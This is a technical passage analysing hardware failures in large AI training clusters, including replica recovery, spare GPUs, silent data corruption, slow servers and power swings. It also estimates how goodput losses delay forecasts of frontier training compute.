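Nobody has published the loss curve of a full-length run on 100,000 or more chips that dropped and readmitted replicas throughout. The closest example is Gemini 2.5, which Google trained this way. Any harm from missing replicas at that scale was too small to stop Google from producing a competitive model, but there is no matching run without failures to compare Gemini 2.5 with.

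### Recomputing what the lost replica would have done

A job could avoid any effect on model quality by having other chips compute the missing gradient. In *SPARe*, Lee and colleagues propose a way to do this with less overhead than the full duplication once suggested for supercomputers.

Their system gives each replica its usual share of the batch, plus a list of reserve shares that belong to other replicas. While everything works, each replica computes only its usual share. After a failure, the survivors also compute reserve shares until they have covered the whole batch, and the software reorders their lists to keep the number of rounds low. With k of N replicas gone, they need at least

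N/(N − k), rounded up

rounds per step. The rounding is expensive. If one replica out of 600 fails, the survivors have only 0.2% more work to share, but they do it in whole rounds, so each step takes two rounds instead of one. Once more than half the replicas have failed, it takes at least three.

Failed replicas stay out until the surviving replicas' lists no longer cover every share, at which point the whole job restarts. With 600 replicas and 20 shares on each list, the job restarts after 426 failures on average. Until then, it does about 2.8 times the normal computation per step on average, compared with 20 times if it kept 20 full copies of the work.

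In Lee and colleagues' harsh case of 600,000 GPUs, training with the best settings took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as it would have without failures. The job was running 87 to 97% of the time, but much of its work was redundant, so its goodput was only 34 to 43% of a failure-free run's. Conventional replication took 3.9 to 6.1 times as long as a failure-free run.

Leaving the missing replica out for a while would cost far less. If each takes an hour to come back and one fails every 5 minutes, 12 are missing on average. That is 6% of the work with 200 replicas, or 1.2% with 1,000. Adding a 30-second stall for each failure would leave a goodput of 85 to 89%, not counting checkpoints. Even with Meta's 3-minute stall, it would be 52 to 54%. (The *SPARe* simulation assumes that survivors regroup almost instantly.)

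The extra computation in *SPARe* guarantees that every step uses the full batch. Doing two or three times the computation would be worthwhile only if smaller batches seriously harmed training, and neither Meta's nor Google's tests suggest that they do. The method might still suit a job that has to reproduce a particular sequence of updates.

### A comparison on the same eight GPUs

The systems above are difficult to compare directly because they ran on different hardware with different assumptions. Aljbab and Barrak used the same eight GPUs to test several recovery methods and several ways of dividing up a model. Their results support two parts of the case for continuing without a failed replica.

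Losing a worker reduces output by roughly that worker's share. A set-up with seven workers and a central server slowed by 13.7% when one worker failed, close to the one-seventh (14.3%) of its workers that it had lost. The central server detected the failure after about 5 seconds, as long as it was set to wait for a reply.

The other is that waiting to detect the failure can take much longer than restoring the state. In the set-ups that halted, detection took about 10 minutes because that was the default timeout in the communication software. When Aljbab and Barrak set the timeout to 30 seconds or 2 minutes, detection took almost exactly that long. By their estimates, restoring the state took only 0.02 seconds from another server's memory and 0.16 seconds from disk. Meta's 60-second timeout could therefore be shorter, although a very short one might expel replicas that are slow but still working.

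The benchmark can't show which recovery method is best for a large job. Of 133 workable combinations of set-up, method and failure pattern, Aljbab and Barrak observed what happened after the failure in only 10, and estimated the recovery time for the rest. They didn't run the method closest to elastic training, in which the surviving hardware forms a new group, but assumed that regrouping would take 0.7 seconds, far less than the tens of seconds it takes Google on large clusters.

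### Memory for the extra copies

A job can continue after losing a replica only if every other replica holds a complete copy of the model and optimizer state. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, each copy takes up 24 TB, or 2.9 GB per GPU when divided among the 8,192 GPUs in one of Meta's replicas. If all 98,304 GPUs shared a single copy, each would hold only 0.24 GB, but any failure would destroy part of that copy.

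Smaller replicas reduce the work lost when one fails but need more memory per GPU. With 20 replicas instead of 12, a failure would remove 5% of the cluster instead of 8.3%, and each GPU would hold 4.9 GB of state. With 100 replicas, a failure would remove only 1%, but the state would take up 24 GB per GPU, nearly a third of an H100's memory, before counting gradients and intermediate results. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moves optimizer state to host memory when the GPUs aren't using it.

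Decoupled DiLoCo needs similar copies. Each learner holds the full model and copies its weights to host memory after every step, so it can send fragments while training continues. The synchronizer keeps another copy of the weights, along with its own optimizer's state, on separate machines without GPUs or TPUs.

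## Losses that checkpoints do not cover: spares, silent errors and slow machines

A failed replica can return quickly only if a spare machine is ready, but spares do no training while they wait. Faulty machines can also waste computing time without stopping the job, by returning wrong results or by running slowly. The formulas for checkpoints and restarts leave out these losses.

### How many spares a cluster needs

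Epoch AI estimates the number of spares for a million GPUs in 125,000 servers. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, 20 servers fail every hour. If each takes a day to replace, the number out of service at any time is

20 × 24 = 480

or about 0.4% of the cluster. (Epoch AI rounds this to 0.3%.) Because 480 is an average and failures come at random, a pool of that size would run out about half the time. About 550 spares would almost always be enough, and that is still only 0.44%.

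ServerNews reports that Meta's Prometheus cluster keeps eight of the 72 GPUs in each rack as spares. This 11% share is nearly 30 times Epoch AI's.

Most of the difference comes from the size of the failure domain. If a fault removes d GPUs for T hours, and there is one fault per m GPU-hours, the share of the cluster out of service is about

d × T / m

With a one-day repair and an m of 50,000, this is 0.4% for eight-GPU servers and 3.5% for 72-GPU racks.

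Most faults in Meta's racks break only one tray of two GPUs, but a tray in another rack is a poor substitute because engineers place the parts of a model that exchange the most data within one rack, where the connections are fastest. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* (2026) cites a measurement by Hugging Face in which training slowed by 43% when tensor-parallel traffic moved from fast connections like these to the ordinary network. Without a spare tray in the same rack, the job therefore has to give up the whole rack, including 70 working GPUs, until someone repairs the broken tray.

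Quirk and colleagues modeled both options for a cluster of 73,728 GPUs with 24-hour repairs. Without spares inside the racks, 8.6% of the racks must be kept as spares, about twice the share that is broken on average, because each of the cluster's four zones needs enough spares for days with more failures than usual. With eight spares in each rack, the cluster needs only 1.4% in spare racks, but the total reserve rises to 12.5%.

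Meta still prefers the larger reserve because idle GPUs leave some of the rack's power budget unused, and the working GPUs can use it to run 3.4% faster. In the model, this speedup more than makes up for the extra idle GPUs, so the cluster's output is about 2% higher.

Failures alone probably don't explain why Meta keeps eight spares rather than two. At the model's failure rates, a rack has 0.04 broken trays on average, so one spare tray would nearly always be enough. The reason may be that developers usually split models by powers of two, and 64 is the largest power of two below 72. SkyPilot gives the example of spreading the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over 64 GPUs. The other layouts that Quirk and colleagues considered also use powers of two, with 32 GPUs out of 36 or 16 out of 18. However, Prometheus failed much more often in its first months, so the extra spares may have been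 useful then.

Smaller failure domains would need fewer spares. With groups of 18 GPUs and no spares inside them, the reserve falls to 2.6%. But training is about 14% slower than with groups of 72, which is a much larger loss than the spares.

### Google's blocks of 64 chips

Google faces the same problem with its TPUs. Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, describe a pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips, Google's seventh generation, arranged in 144 blocks of 64 that Google calls cubes. One bad chip or link makes a whole cube unfit for a large job.

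They treat each cube as an independent trial with a probability p of being healthy. The chance that at least k of n cubes are healthy is then a sum of binomial terms:

P(at least k healthy) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cubes out of n. Google's model predicts that at least 130 cubes, or 8,320 chips, will be healthy for 95% of the month. For 99% availability, a customer should plan on 125 cubes, or 8,000 chips.

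The 95% figure implies that a cube is unavailable about 6% of the time. If faults were the only cause, each fault would take a cube out of service for about two days at Llama 3's failure rate.

| Cluster | Chips that one fault usually removes | Share kept out of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for a million GPUs | 8 | 0.4% |
| Quirk and colleagues, spare racks only | 72 | 8.6% |
| Quirk and colleagues, spares in each rack plus spare racks | 2 | 12.5% |
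| Ironwood pod, 130 of 144 cubes (Vasudev and Pichika) | 64 | 9.7% |

Chips outside the main job can do other work. Google's customers can use the remaining cubes for experiments or for running finished models, and can still use the working chips in an unhealthy cube. Epoch AI suggests giving spares low-priority work that operators can stop at any time. *TrainMover* (2024) reports that the Llama 3 run used about 16,000 of the 24,000 GPUs in its cluster, which left about a third outside the job. At Prometheus, however, a spare that did other work would use the power that now speeds up its neighbors.

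### Whether Prometheus's goodput includes its spares

For Muse Wonder, Lee and colleagues report goodput of more than 85% in pre-training and more than 90% in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. They don't say whether they count idle spares as lost time.

Meta reported goodput above 90% for its reinforcement-learning runs, which suggests that it left spare GPUs out of the calculation. If 8 of every 72 GPUs counted as idle, goodput could not exceed 64/72, or 88.9%, even if nothing failed. These runs may instead have kept fewer spares. The pre-training figure could include the spares, but interruptions and checkpoints would then have taken up only about 4% of the working GPUs' time. Meta most likely used the same definition for both figures, so the pre-training figure probably leaves the spares out too.

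In that case, the share of the installed GPUs' time that went into useful pre-training was at least

0.85 × 64/72 = 0.76

or 76%. The corresponding figure for reinforcement learning is 80%. If the working GPUs ran 3.4% faster because of the spares, pre-training output was equivalent to about 78%.

Quirk and colleagues count idle spares as a loss. Their planning measure, cluster effective training time, is 68.5% for racks with eight spares. Dividing by the 87.5% of GPUs that are working excludes the spares and gives 78%, the figure to compare with Meta's 85%. They assume that failures are somewhat more frequent than in Meta's Muse Wonder runs, and that the whole job restarts after each one, which takes 6 minutes plus a minute to detect the fault.

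### How one wrong number spreads

Spares help only after someone knows which machine is faulty, and silent data corruption raises no error to show which one it is. GPUs have hardware protection against many errors, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) points out that faults in unprotected circuits can still produce wrong results.

The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for training, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by less than 1%, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Small errors may be lost in the ordinary noise of training, but large ones can quickly produce infinities or NaN ("not a number") values, which at least make the problem visible.

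Suppose a chip in one of 12 replicas computes a gradient value as 1,200 when it should be close to zero. After averaging, the value is off by about 100, and every replica applies the same wrong update. The optimizer's running averages also carry the error into later steps. The 12 copies of the model still match, so comparing them afterward would not reveal the error. Wan and colleagues note that averaging also makes it harder to tell which machine caused the error.

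Restarting from the latest checkpoint may not help, because the job keeps saving after the error. If it saves every 100 steps and engineers notice the problem 1,000 steps later, the last ten checkpoints are corrupt. With Meta's 20-second steps, going back far enough means repeating at least 5.6 hours of training. Checkpoints in memory would not help if each new one overwrites the last, so the job also needs older copies in storage.

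### Seven servers at Meta

The best production evidence is still the 37 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues traced to seven servers in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Each search for a faulty server took at least several hours. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server held that part of the model, then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

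The number 32 may be a clue to the cause, because Nvidia GPUs run their threads in groups of 32, called warps. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* simulated faults in the circuits of a data-center GPU for three million simulator-hours and found errors that line up with these groups. Meta's case fits this pattern, although Salpekar and colleagues don't make the connection.

Seven servers out of about 4,000 is 1.8 per thousand. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives a similar figure for Meta's whole fleet, about one affected machine in 1,000, and a rate of one event every one to two weeks for large training runs. If the 32,000-GPU job's average interruption rate applies to the list of causes, the job lasted about 74 days. In that case, engineers found a new faulty server every 10 or 11 days, but these servers interrupted the job every two days, because each caused about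 five interruptions before engineers removed it.

Training must have continued during most of the searches, possibly with the faulty server still in the job. Seven days of searching would be more than 9% of the run, but Salpekar and colleagues report that the job lost only 3 to 5% of its time to all causes.

Wan and colleagues describe a similar problem at ByteDance, an error that occurred only with certain number formats and came and went unpredictably. Engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests, outside the training job, to find the machines responsible. Bad data or a bug in the program can also produce NaN values. Of four NaN incidents in one month of ByteDance's large jobs, three came from the infrastructure and one from users' code.

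### Checking by repeating the calculation

A wrong result often looks plausible, so the most reliable check is to repeat the calculation. Ordinary training does not repeat exactly, because computers round after each addition and GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time. Meta therefore wrote a deterministic version of its training program, which turns off the faster methods that cause these differences. Each server runs the same steps on the same data, and a server whose checkpoint differs from the others is suspect. The test can still miss an intermittent fault that doesn't occur while it runs.

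During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google's Gemini Team used a system that immediately repeated any step whose metrics looked suspicious. It compared checksums, which are short summaries of each chip's intermediate results, to find where the two attempts differed. This identified faulty chips within a few minutes, compared with many hours in earlier runs. The system repeated only about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware error, so errors were confirmed in about one step in 6,700. The method can find only errors that disturb the metrics.

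Small errors are harder to catch. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector on two models, with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, by deliberately corrupting values during the forward pass. The detector caught 41 to 43% of faults that changed 10 values and 78 to 86% of those that changed 100,000. Across all fault sizes, it caught 63% in one model and 71% in the other. Part of the detector repeats some of the attention calculation, in which the model relates pieces of text to one another. This part caught every error in the values it protects. The detector raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. At 20 seconds per step, that would be one every nine hours, and each would require repeating a step.

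Running every operation twice would give more complete protection. *SpareTrain* (Park et al., 2026) reduced the overhead to between 3 and 14% on up to 32 GPUs. Many training programs already recompute intermediate results during the backward pass to save memory, and SpareTrain uses that second calculation as a check. It runs the remaining checks when GPUs would otherwise be idle. Even 3% is 12 times the share of steps that Google repeated, so full duplication makes sense only if errors too small to disturb the metrics seriously harm the model.

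There is little evidence on whether they do. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) found that a fault in a single place can noticeably corrupt training, depending on the bit, the operation and the stage of the step. Its experiments used simulated faults and did not cover distributed training. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent defects that only sometimes show up, and describes their cumulative effect on finished models as largely unexplored. No published experiment compares two frontier-scale runs that differ only in silent errors, and such a comparison would be extremely expensive.

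### Machines that are slow but not broken

A server that runs 10% slow can slow a whole synchronous job by 10%. This loss lowers MFU rather than goodput, because the job never stops. It is therefore easy to miss in reliability statistics, but a measured average MFU already includes it.

*TrainMover* cites a ByteDance finding that slow machines delayed 42.5% of training jobs by at least 10%, which means an average loss of at least 4% per job. It also cites an Alibaba report of delays of up to 90% in the completion time of large jobs. By contrast, Wan and colleagues list only 442 drops in MFU and 5,506 hangs among 778,135 ByteDance jobs over three months. The jobs and definitions differ, but the gap suggests that most slowdowns are never recorded as incidents.

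Finding the slow machine takes care because all the others slow down with it. Salpekar and colleagues add up the time that each GPU spends in data exchanges. Healthy GPUs reach each exchange early and wait for the slow one, so the slow one has the lowest total. Meta's tool collects the data every 5 to 20 seconds and analyzes a job of 32,000 GPUs in less than 5 seconds.

Some servers pass the usual health checks but are slow under the communication patterns of real training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues presented NodeSweep, a system for finding such servers, in the industry track at MLSys 2026. It combines monitoring during training with separate tests of each server. Removing weak servers raised MFU by a factor of up to 1.7 and cut the variation between runs from 20% to 1%. The 1.7 figure probably reflects a cluster with serious problems, and a well-maintained one would probably gain less.

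### Faults that hit many chips at once

A problem with power, cooling or firmware can affect every machine in a building, including the spares. The binomial model for Ironwood pods doesn't allow for this, since it treats cubes as independent.

Meta's training of Llama 3 caused power swings of tens of megawatts, and Google (2025) also describes megawatt-scale swings within seconds or milliseconds during large pre-training runs. Google's Ironwood system has hardware and software features to smooth them out. Smoothing can also slow a recovery, as it did in Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs.

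Cooling has caused smaller losses so far. Midday heat changed Llama 3's throughput by 1 to 2%, according to Tom's Hardware, because GPUs adjust their speed to temperature. Cooling failures caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Network faults were more common. A failed switch can cut off many servers at once, but the job can restart without them if enough spares are connected to other switches.

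Firmware updates are a more common way for one change to affect a whole fleet. In *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release*, Vashishtha (2026), a release engineer for AI hardware, describes an update that lowered each chip's power limit to keep racks within their power budget. Every component passed its own test, but a standard training benchmark ran 5% slower. The firmware team had expected the slowdown but had not told the people responsible for performance. The engineers lost three days going back to the previous version.

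Operators limit such damage by updating a few machines first. This catches servers that fail to restart, but Vashishtha warns that some faults appear only when hundreds of chips communicate under full load, or after hours of work. His team therefore tests each release on separate clusters for several days, and moves the machines to the new version and back 20 times. The rollout then takes two weeks, and no two zones in a region update on the same day. When a release contains a fix, this slow rollout leaves some machines with the old fault for up to two weeks longer.

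None of these estimates includes the largest disasters. Epoch AI mentions earthquakes, hurricanes, fires and power outages, but says its analysis does not account for them. A checkpoint stored at another site would save the model, but the run would still lose the time until the cluster works again. In a 100-day run, each day without power loses 1% of the scheduled time.

### Which losses grow with the cluster

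The share of chips needed as spares stays about the same as a cluster grows, because d × T / m doesn't contain N. It may fall slightly, since a larger shared pool needs a proportionally smaller margin for an unusually high number of failures. The share rises when chip makers connect more GPUs into one failure domain, as they did when they moved from servers of eight to racks of 72.

Silent errors and slow machines become more of a problem as clusters grow. The second row of the table is scaled up from Meta's rate of seven faulty servers in 74 days. The third row is only an illustration, based on the assumption that one eight-GPU server in 10,000 is running 10% slow at any moment.

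| | 32,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs | 1 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU servers out for repair, on average | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Time between newly faulty servers with numerical errors | 10.5 days | 3.4 days | 8 hours |
| Chance that at least one server is running 10% slow | 33% | 71% | Almost 100% |

If each search took a day, a million-GPU cluster would have about three under way at any time, and the job would rarely be free of corrupt results. Automatic detection within minutes, as in the Gemini 2.5 run, would keep the loss small. The eight-hour figure may be too pessimistic, because some of Meta's seven servers could have been faulty from the start. In that case, operators of a larger cluster would find more faulty servers in the first weeks but fewer afterward.

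In the example, the average loss from slow machines rises from about 3% at 32,000 GPUs to 7% at 100,000. It can't exceed 10% however many slow servers there are, because the job waits only for the slowest one. But a bigger cluster is more likely to include a server that is 30% or 50% slow, which would raise that limit until operators removed the server.

Power swings grow roughly in proportion to the number of chips that pause together. If a million GPUs behaved like the 16,384 that trained Llama 3, the swing would be at least 600 megawatts. A cluster of that size would need equipment to smooth its power draw, or software that keeps the chips from all pausing at once.

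## What the lost time does to forecasts of training compute

Training compute is proportional to goodput, so a run with a goodput of 80% does about 18% less training than the same run at 97%. If runs keep growing at the recent rate, they make up the difference in six weeks. Failures would matter much more to forecasts if goodput kept falling as developers added chips, because training compute would then grow more slowly.

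### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest pre-training runs at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028.

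Training compute has grown because developers have used more chips, faster chips and longer runs. Epoch AI estimated that, for models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of runs 1.53-fold. These multiply to about 3.6, a little below the 4.2-fold annual growth in compute for the same models, because many models lack data on at least one factor.

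A newer estimate from Epoch AI puts the growth in training time at 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If chip speed has kept its earlier pace, fivefold growth in compute leaves

5 / (1.41 × 1.4) ≈ 2.5

as the yearly growth in the number of chips. (This figure also absorbs any gains from better utilization or lower-precision arithmetic.)

Of the three factors, only the number of chips makes interruptions more frequent. A longer run has more interruptions in total but loses the same share of its time, and a faster chip does more work between interruptions. Growth in training compute may soon depend more on adding chips, because runs may stop getting longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, since a developer would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval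 from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would require about 3.5 times as many chips each year.

### What the forecasts assume about lost time

The best-known forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), concludes that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Epoch AI converts chips into compute by multiplying 16 million H100s by their peak speed at 8-bit precision, a duration of six months and a utilization of 40%. The calculation has no separate factor for goodput.

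Epoch AI's assumed utilization of 40% allows for little lost time. With an MFU of 38 to 43% and 90% goodput, Llama 3's overall utilization would have been 34 to 39%. A run with 80% goodput would need an MFU of 50% to reach 40%. In an appendix on communication delays, Epoch AI acknowledges that utilization worsens with scale and that its chip count is therefore an underestimate, but it doesn't quantify the effect.

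*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provides the compute projections behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI research becomes largely automated within a few years. Dean expects the leading company's total compute to grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027, and converts chips into FLOP at an MFU of 40%, again with no goodput factor. But failures hardly threaten most of the compute in this forecast, because Dean expects the company to spend only about a fifth of it on training runs by the end of 2027, and most of the rest on research experiments, generating data and serving customers.

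Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends existing trends to project models with 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. If Grok 4 is the starting point, that means 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Forecasts that extend a trend in this way already include the goodput of past runs, since the trend describes computing that developers actually did. Lost time makes them too high only if goodput falls below its past level. By contrast, a forecast that starts from a number of chips should subtract all the lost time.

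### A delay of weeks or months

Suppose that goodput falls from a to b and then stays there. Developers need a/b times as much raw computing to reach the same result. If training compute grows g-fold a year, they reach that level after a further d years, where g^d = a/b. The delay is therefore

d = ln(a/b) / ln(g)

The table starts from 97%, the top of the range that Meta reported for its job on 32,000 GPUs. The last column uses the growth rate of new AI computing capacity worldwide.

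| Goodput falls from 97% to | Delay at g = 5 | At g = 4 | At g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (Prometheus pre-training, lower bound) | 1.0 months | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 80% (Meta's projection with partial recovery) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 76% (Prometheus, if idle spares count as lost) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 57% (100,000 GPUs, full restarts, random failures) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| 44% (Meta's own figure for full restarts) | 5.9 | 6.8 | 10.4 |

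Even in the worst case, the lost time delays reaching a given level of training compute by less than a year. The production figures from Prometheus imply a delay of one to two months at the current growth rate, which is small next to the uncertainty in the growth rate itself. Over four years, growing fivefold rather than fourfold a year changes training compute by a factor of 2.4, more than the difference between 97% and 44% goodput.

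The same loss takes longer to make up when growth is slower. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so their compute could grow faster than chip production as they took a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that this could end within a few years. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. In the extreme case where faster chips are the only source of growth, g would be 1.41. A fall from 97% to 80% would then take nearly seven months to make up, and a fall to 44% would take more than two years.

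A gradual decline in goodput has the same total effect as a sudden one of the same size. If goodput fell from 97% to 80% over three years, useful compute would grow 4.7-fold a year instead of fivefold during that period, and growth would then return to its old rate.

### When growth itself slows

The delay formula assumes that goodput stays at b while the developer catches up. But if catching up requires more chips, each addition lowers goodput further. The model used earlier for a job with full restarts gives its useful work as

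W = N e^(−RN/m)

where N is the number of GPUs, R the restart time and m the GPU-hours per interruption. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

d(ln W) / d(ln N) = 1 − RN/m

Using 1% more GPUs adds about (1 − RN/m)% more useful work. The gain is about 0.99% when RN/m is 0.01, 0.5% when RN/m is 0.5, and zero when RN/m reaches 1.

With partial recovery, R becomes the time the whole job stalls. The work lost to the missing replica is a constant share of the total, so it doesn't affect the slope. For separate learners, as in Google DeepMind's system, N is the number of chips in one learner. The table shows the gain from 1% more GPUs with one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, assuming stalls last equally long at every job size.

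| Stall after each failure | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs | 1 million GPUs | 10 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (full restart) | 0.95% | 0.67% | Negative | Negative |
| 3 minutes (Meta's projection) | 0.98% | 0.90% | 0 | Negative |
| 30 seconds (Google's range) | 1.00% | 0.98% | 0.83% | Negative |
| 30 seconds, 16 separate learners | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0.99% | 0.90% |

On a cluster the size of Llama 3's, the method of recovering from failures made almost no difference to the growth of training compute. At 100,000 GPUs, full restarts waste a third of the compute that each additional GPU could provide. If a developer moved from 100,000 to 250,000 GPUs in a year, while faster chips and longer runs doubled the work per GPU, training compute would grow fivefold without failures. It would grow threefold with 10-minute restarts, 4.3-fold with 3-minute stalls and 4.9-fold with 30-second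 stalls.

If the number of GPUs grows by the same factor the following year, to 625,000, the developer with 3-minute stalls gets only 3.4-fold growth, while the one with 30-second stalls still gets 4.7-fold growth. The developer with full restarts should stop at 300,000 GPUs, since adding more would reduce the useful work.

Useful work peaks at N = m/R, so once a single job reaches that size, it can grow only as fast as m/R does. Without improvements in reliability or recovery, training compute would then grow only through faster chips and longer runs, at about twofold a year. Once runs stopped getting longer, it would grow 1.41-fold a year.

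Shortening stalls could raise that ceiling much more than improving reliability could. Meta's latest value of m, on Prometheus, is only slightly higher than its value for Llama 3 two years earlier. If the number of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling m would allow for nine months of growth, while cutting the stall from 10 minutes to 30 seconds would allow for more than three years.

### Why the number of chips matters more than the compute

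It is tempting to estimate failures from the size of a run in FLOP. For a given type of chip this works. An H100 that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, with one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, performs

50,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 7.2 × 10²²

The formula gives the amount of training compute, in FLOP, per interruption. Llama 3 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the formula predicts roughly 530 interruptions. Meta counted 419 in 54 days. At that rate, there would be about 560 over the full training run, which Epoch AI puts at 72 days.

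At that ratio, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would have nearly 3 million interruptions. If the run lasted six months, it would be interrupted every 6 seconds, before it could finish a 20-second step. But nobody plans such a run on H100s at 16-bit precision, and chips twice as fast would halve the number of interruptions.

Prometheus is a first check on whether reliability keeps up. It uses Blackwell GPUs, whose 16-bit speed Dean gives as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, compared with 10¹⁵ for the H100. At 40% MFU and 54,000 GPU-hours per interruption, each Blackwell GPU does about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP per interruption, 2.7 times as much as an H100 in the Llama 3 run. Nearly all of that gain comes from speed, since reliability per chip is about the same.

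Data centers can therefore grow in computing power without having more chips to fail. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If it consisted entirely of Blackwell GPUs, it would have about 600,000 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Hyperion would also have about 600,000 chips if it used Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which Dean projects to be six times as fast as the H100. A job on all of Hyperion would then do 2.5 times as much work per hour as a job on all of Colossus 2, with the same time between interruptions.

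The comparison depends on each new chip being as reliable as the last, which wasn't true of the Frontier supercomputer's GPUs or of Prometheus in its first months.

By 2030, chips might be eight times as fast as an H100 if performance keeps improving by about 40% a year. Epoch AI's 16 million H100s would then be equivalent to 2 million chips, which would have around 170,000 interruptions in six months, or about one every 90 seconds. If each interruption required a full 10-minute restart, there would be almost no useful time left. Goodput would be 14% with 3-minute stalls and 72% with 30-second stalls, before subtracting losses from checkpointing and missing replicas.

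### Longer runs, reinforcement learning and scattered chips

A developer can reduce the number of chips by training for longer. Over nine months, the same 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 1.3 million of these chips, and goodput with 30-second stalls would rise from 72% to 80%. This helps only until runs become so long that the developer would do better to wait and start with better chips.

Reinforcement learning may help more, because much of its computing goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which many small groups of chips can do independently. If one group fails, the others keep generating attempts. Only the chips that update the weights have to stay synchronized.

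For example, suppose that half of 100,000 GPUs generate samples and the other half train. With 10-minute restarts, the training half has a goodput of about 85%, compared with 72% for a single synchronous job on all 100,000. If the generating half keeps working through every interruption, the average across all the GPUs is 92%. If it has to wait each time, the average stays at 85%. The actual figure depends on how far generation can run ahead of training before the samples come from an outdated model.

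Muse Wonder's goodput was higher in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, which also supports this. But Lee and colleagues don't give the number of GPUs in each job, so a difference in size could explain part of the gap. An even split between training and generation is at least plausible, since Dean expects the leading company to spend about 20% of its compute on each by late 2027. This offset applies to forecasts of total training compute, but not to forecasts of the largest pre-training run.

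Developers can also add separate learners during a run, wherever chips are free. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a test with a 2-billion-parameter model in which extra chips were available for half of the total computing. With twice the usual number of learners during those periods, training took 0.75 times as long as without the extra chips. Conventional training with the same extra chips took 1.02 times as long, because moving the model to them and exchanging gradients over longer distances cancelled the gain. With four times the usual number, the figures were 0.62 for separate learners and 0.80 for conventional training. The finished models scored similarly. The test was small, but a system that tolerates failures this way could also draw on several power grids.

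### Compared with power, chips and communication delay

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast estimates the largest run that each of several other constraints would allow by 2030. One constraint is the "latency wall". Signals take time to travel between chips, and a model's layers have to work one after another, so past a certain size a run can't finish in time however many chips it has.

The rows on failures below come from the model above, not from Epoch AI. They assume six months of training on chips eight times as fast as an H100, with 8-bit arithmetic, 40% MFU and one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. They leave out checkpoints and missing replicas.

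| Constraint | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip supply | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |
| Failures, 10-minute restarts | 3 × 10²⁷ at 90% goodput; 1.1 × 10²⁸ at most |
| Failures, 3-minute stalls | 10²⁸ at 90% goodput; 3.7 × 10²⁸ at most |
| Failures, 30-second stalls | 6 × 10²⁸ at 90% goodput; 2.2 × 10²⁹ at most |
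| Failures, 30-second stalls, 16 learners | 9 × 10²⁹ at 90% goodput; 3.6 × 10³⁰ at most |

If developers still restarted the whole job after every failure, failures would limit the largest run before power or chip supply did, and Epoch AI's list of constraints would be missing the tightest one. With the recovery times Google reports, failures limit the run about as much as power at a single site does. If developers also use separate learners, the limit from failures is higher than most of the range for the power limit.

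Failures also tighten the other constraints. Without failures, a six-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 2 million chips. With 30-second stalls, it would need about 3.6 million, because goodput on that many chips would be only 55%. Epoch AI estimates that a run of this size would draw about 6 gigawatts, so 80% more chips would raise the power capacity it needs to about 11 gigawatts. With one interruption per 100,000 GPU-hours, the run would need only 2.4 million chips.

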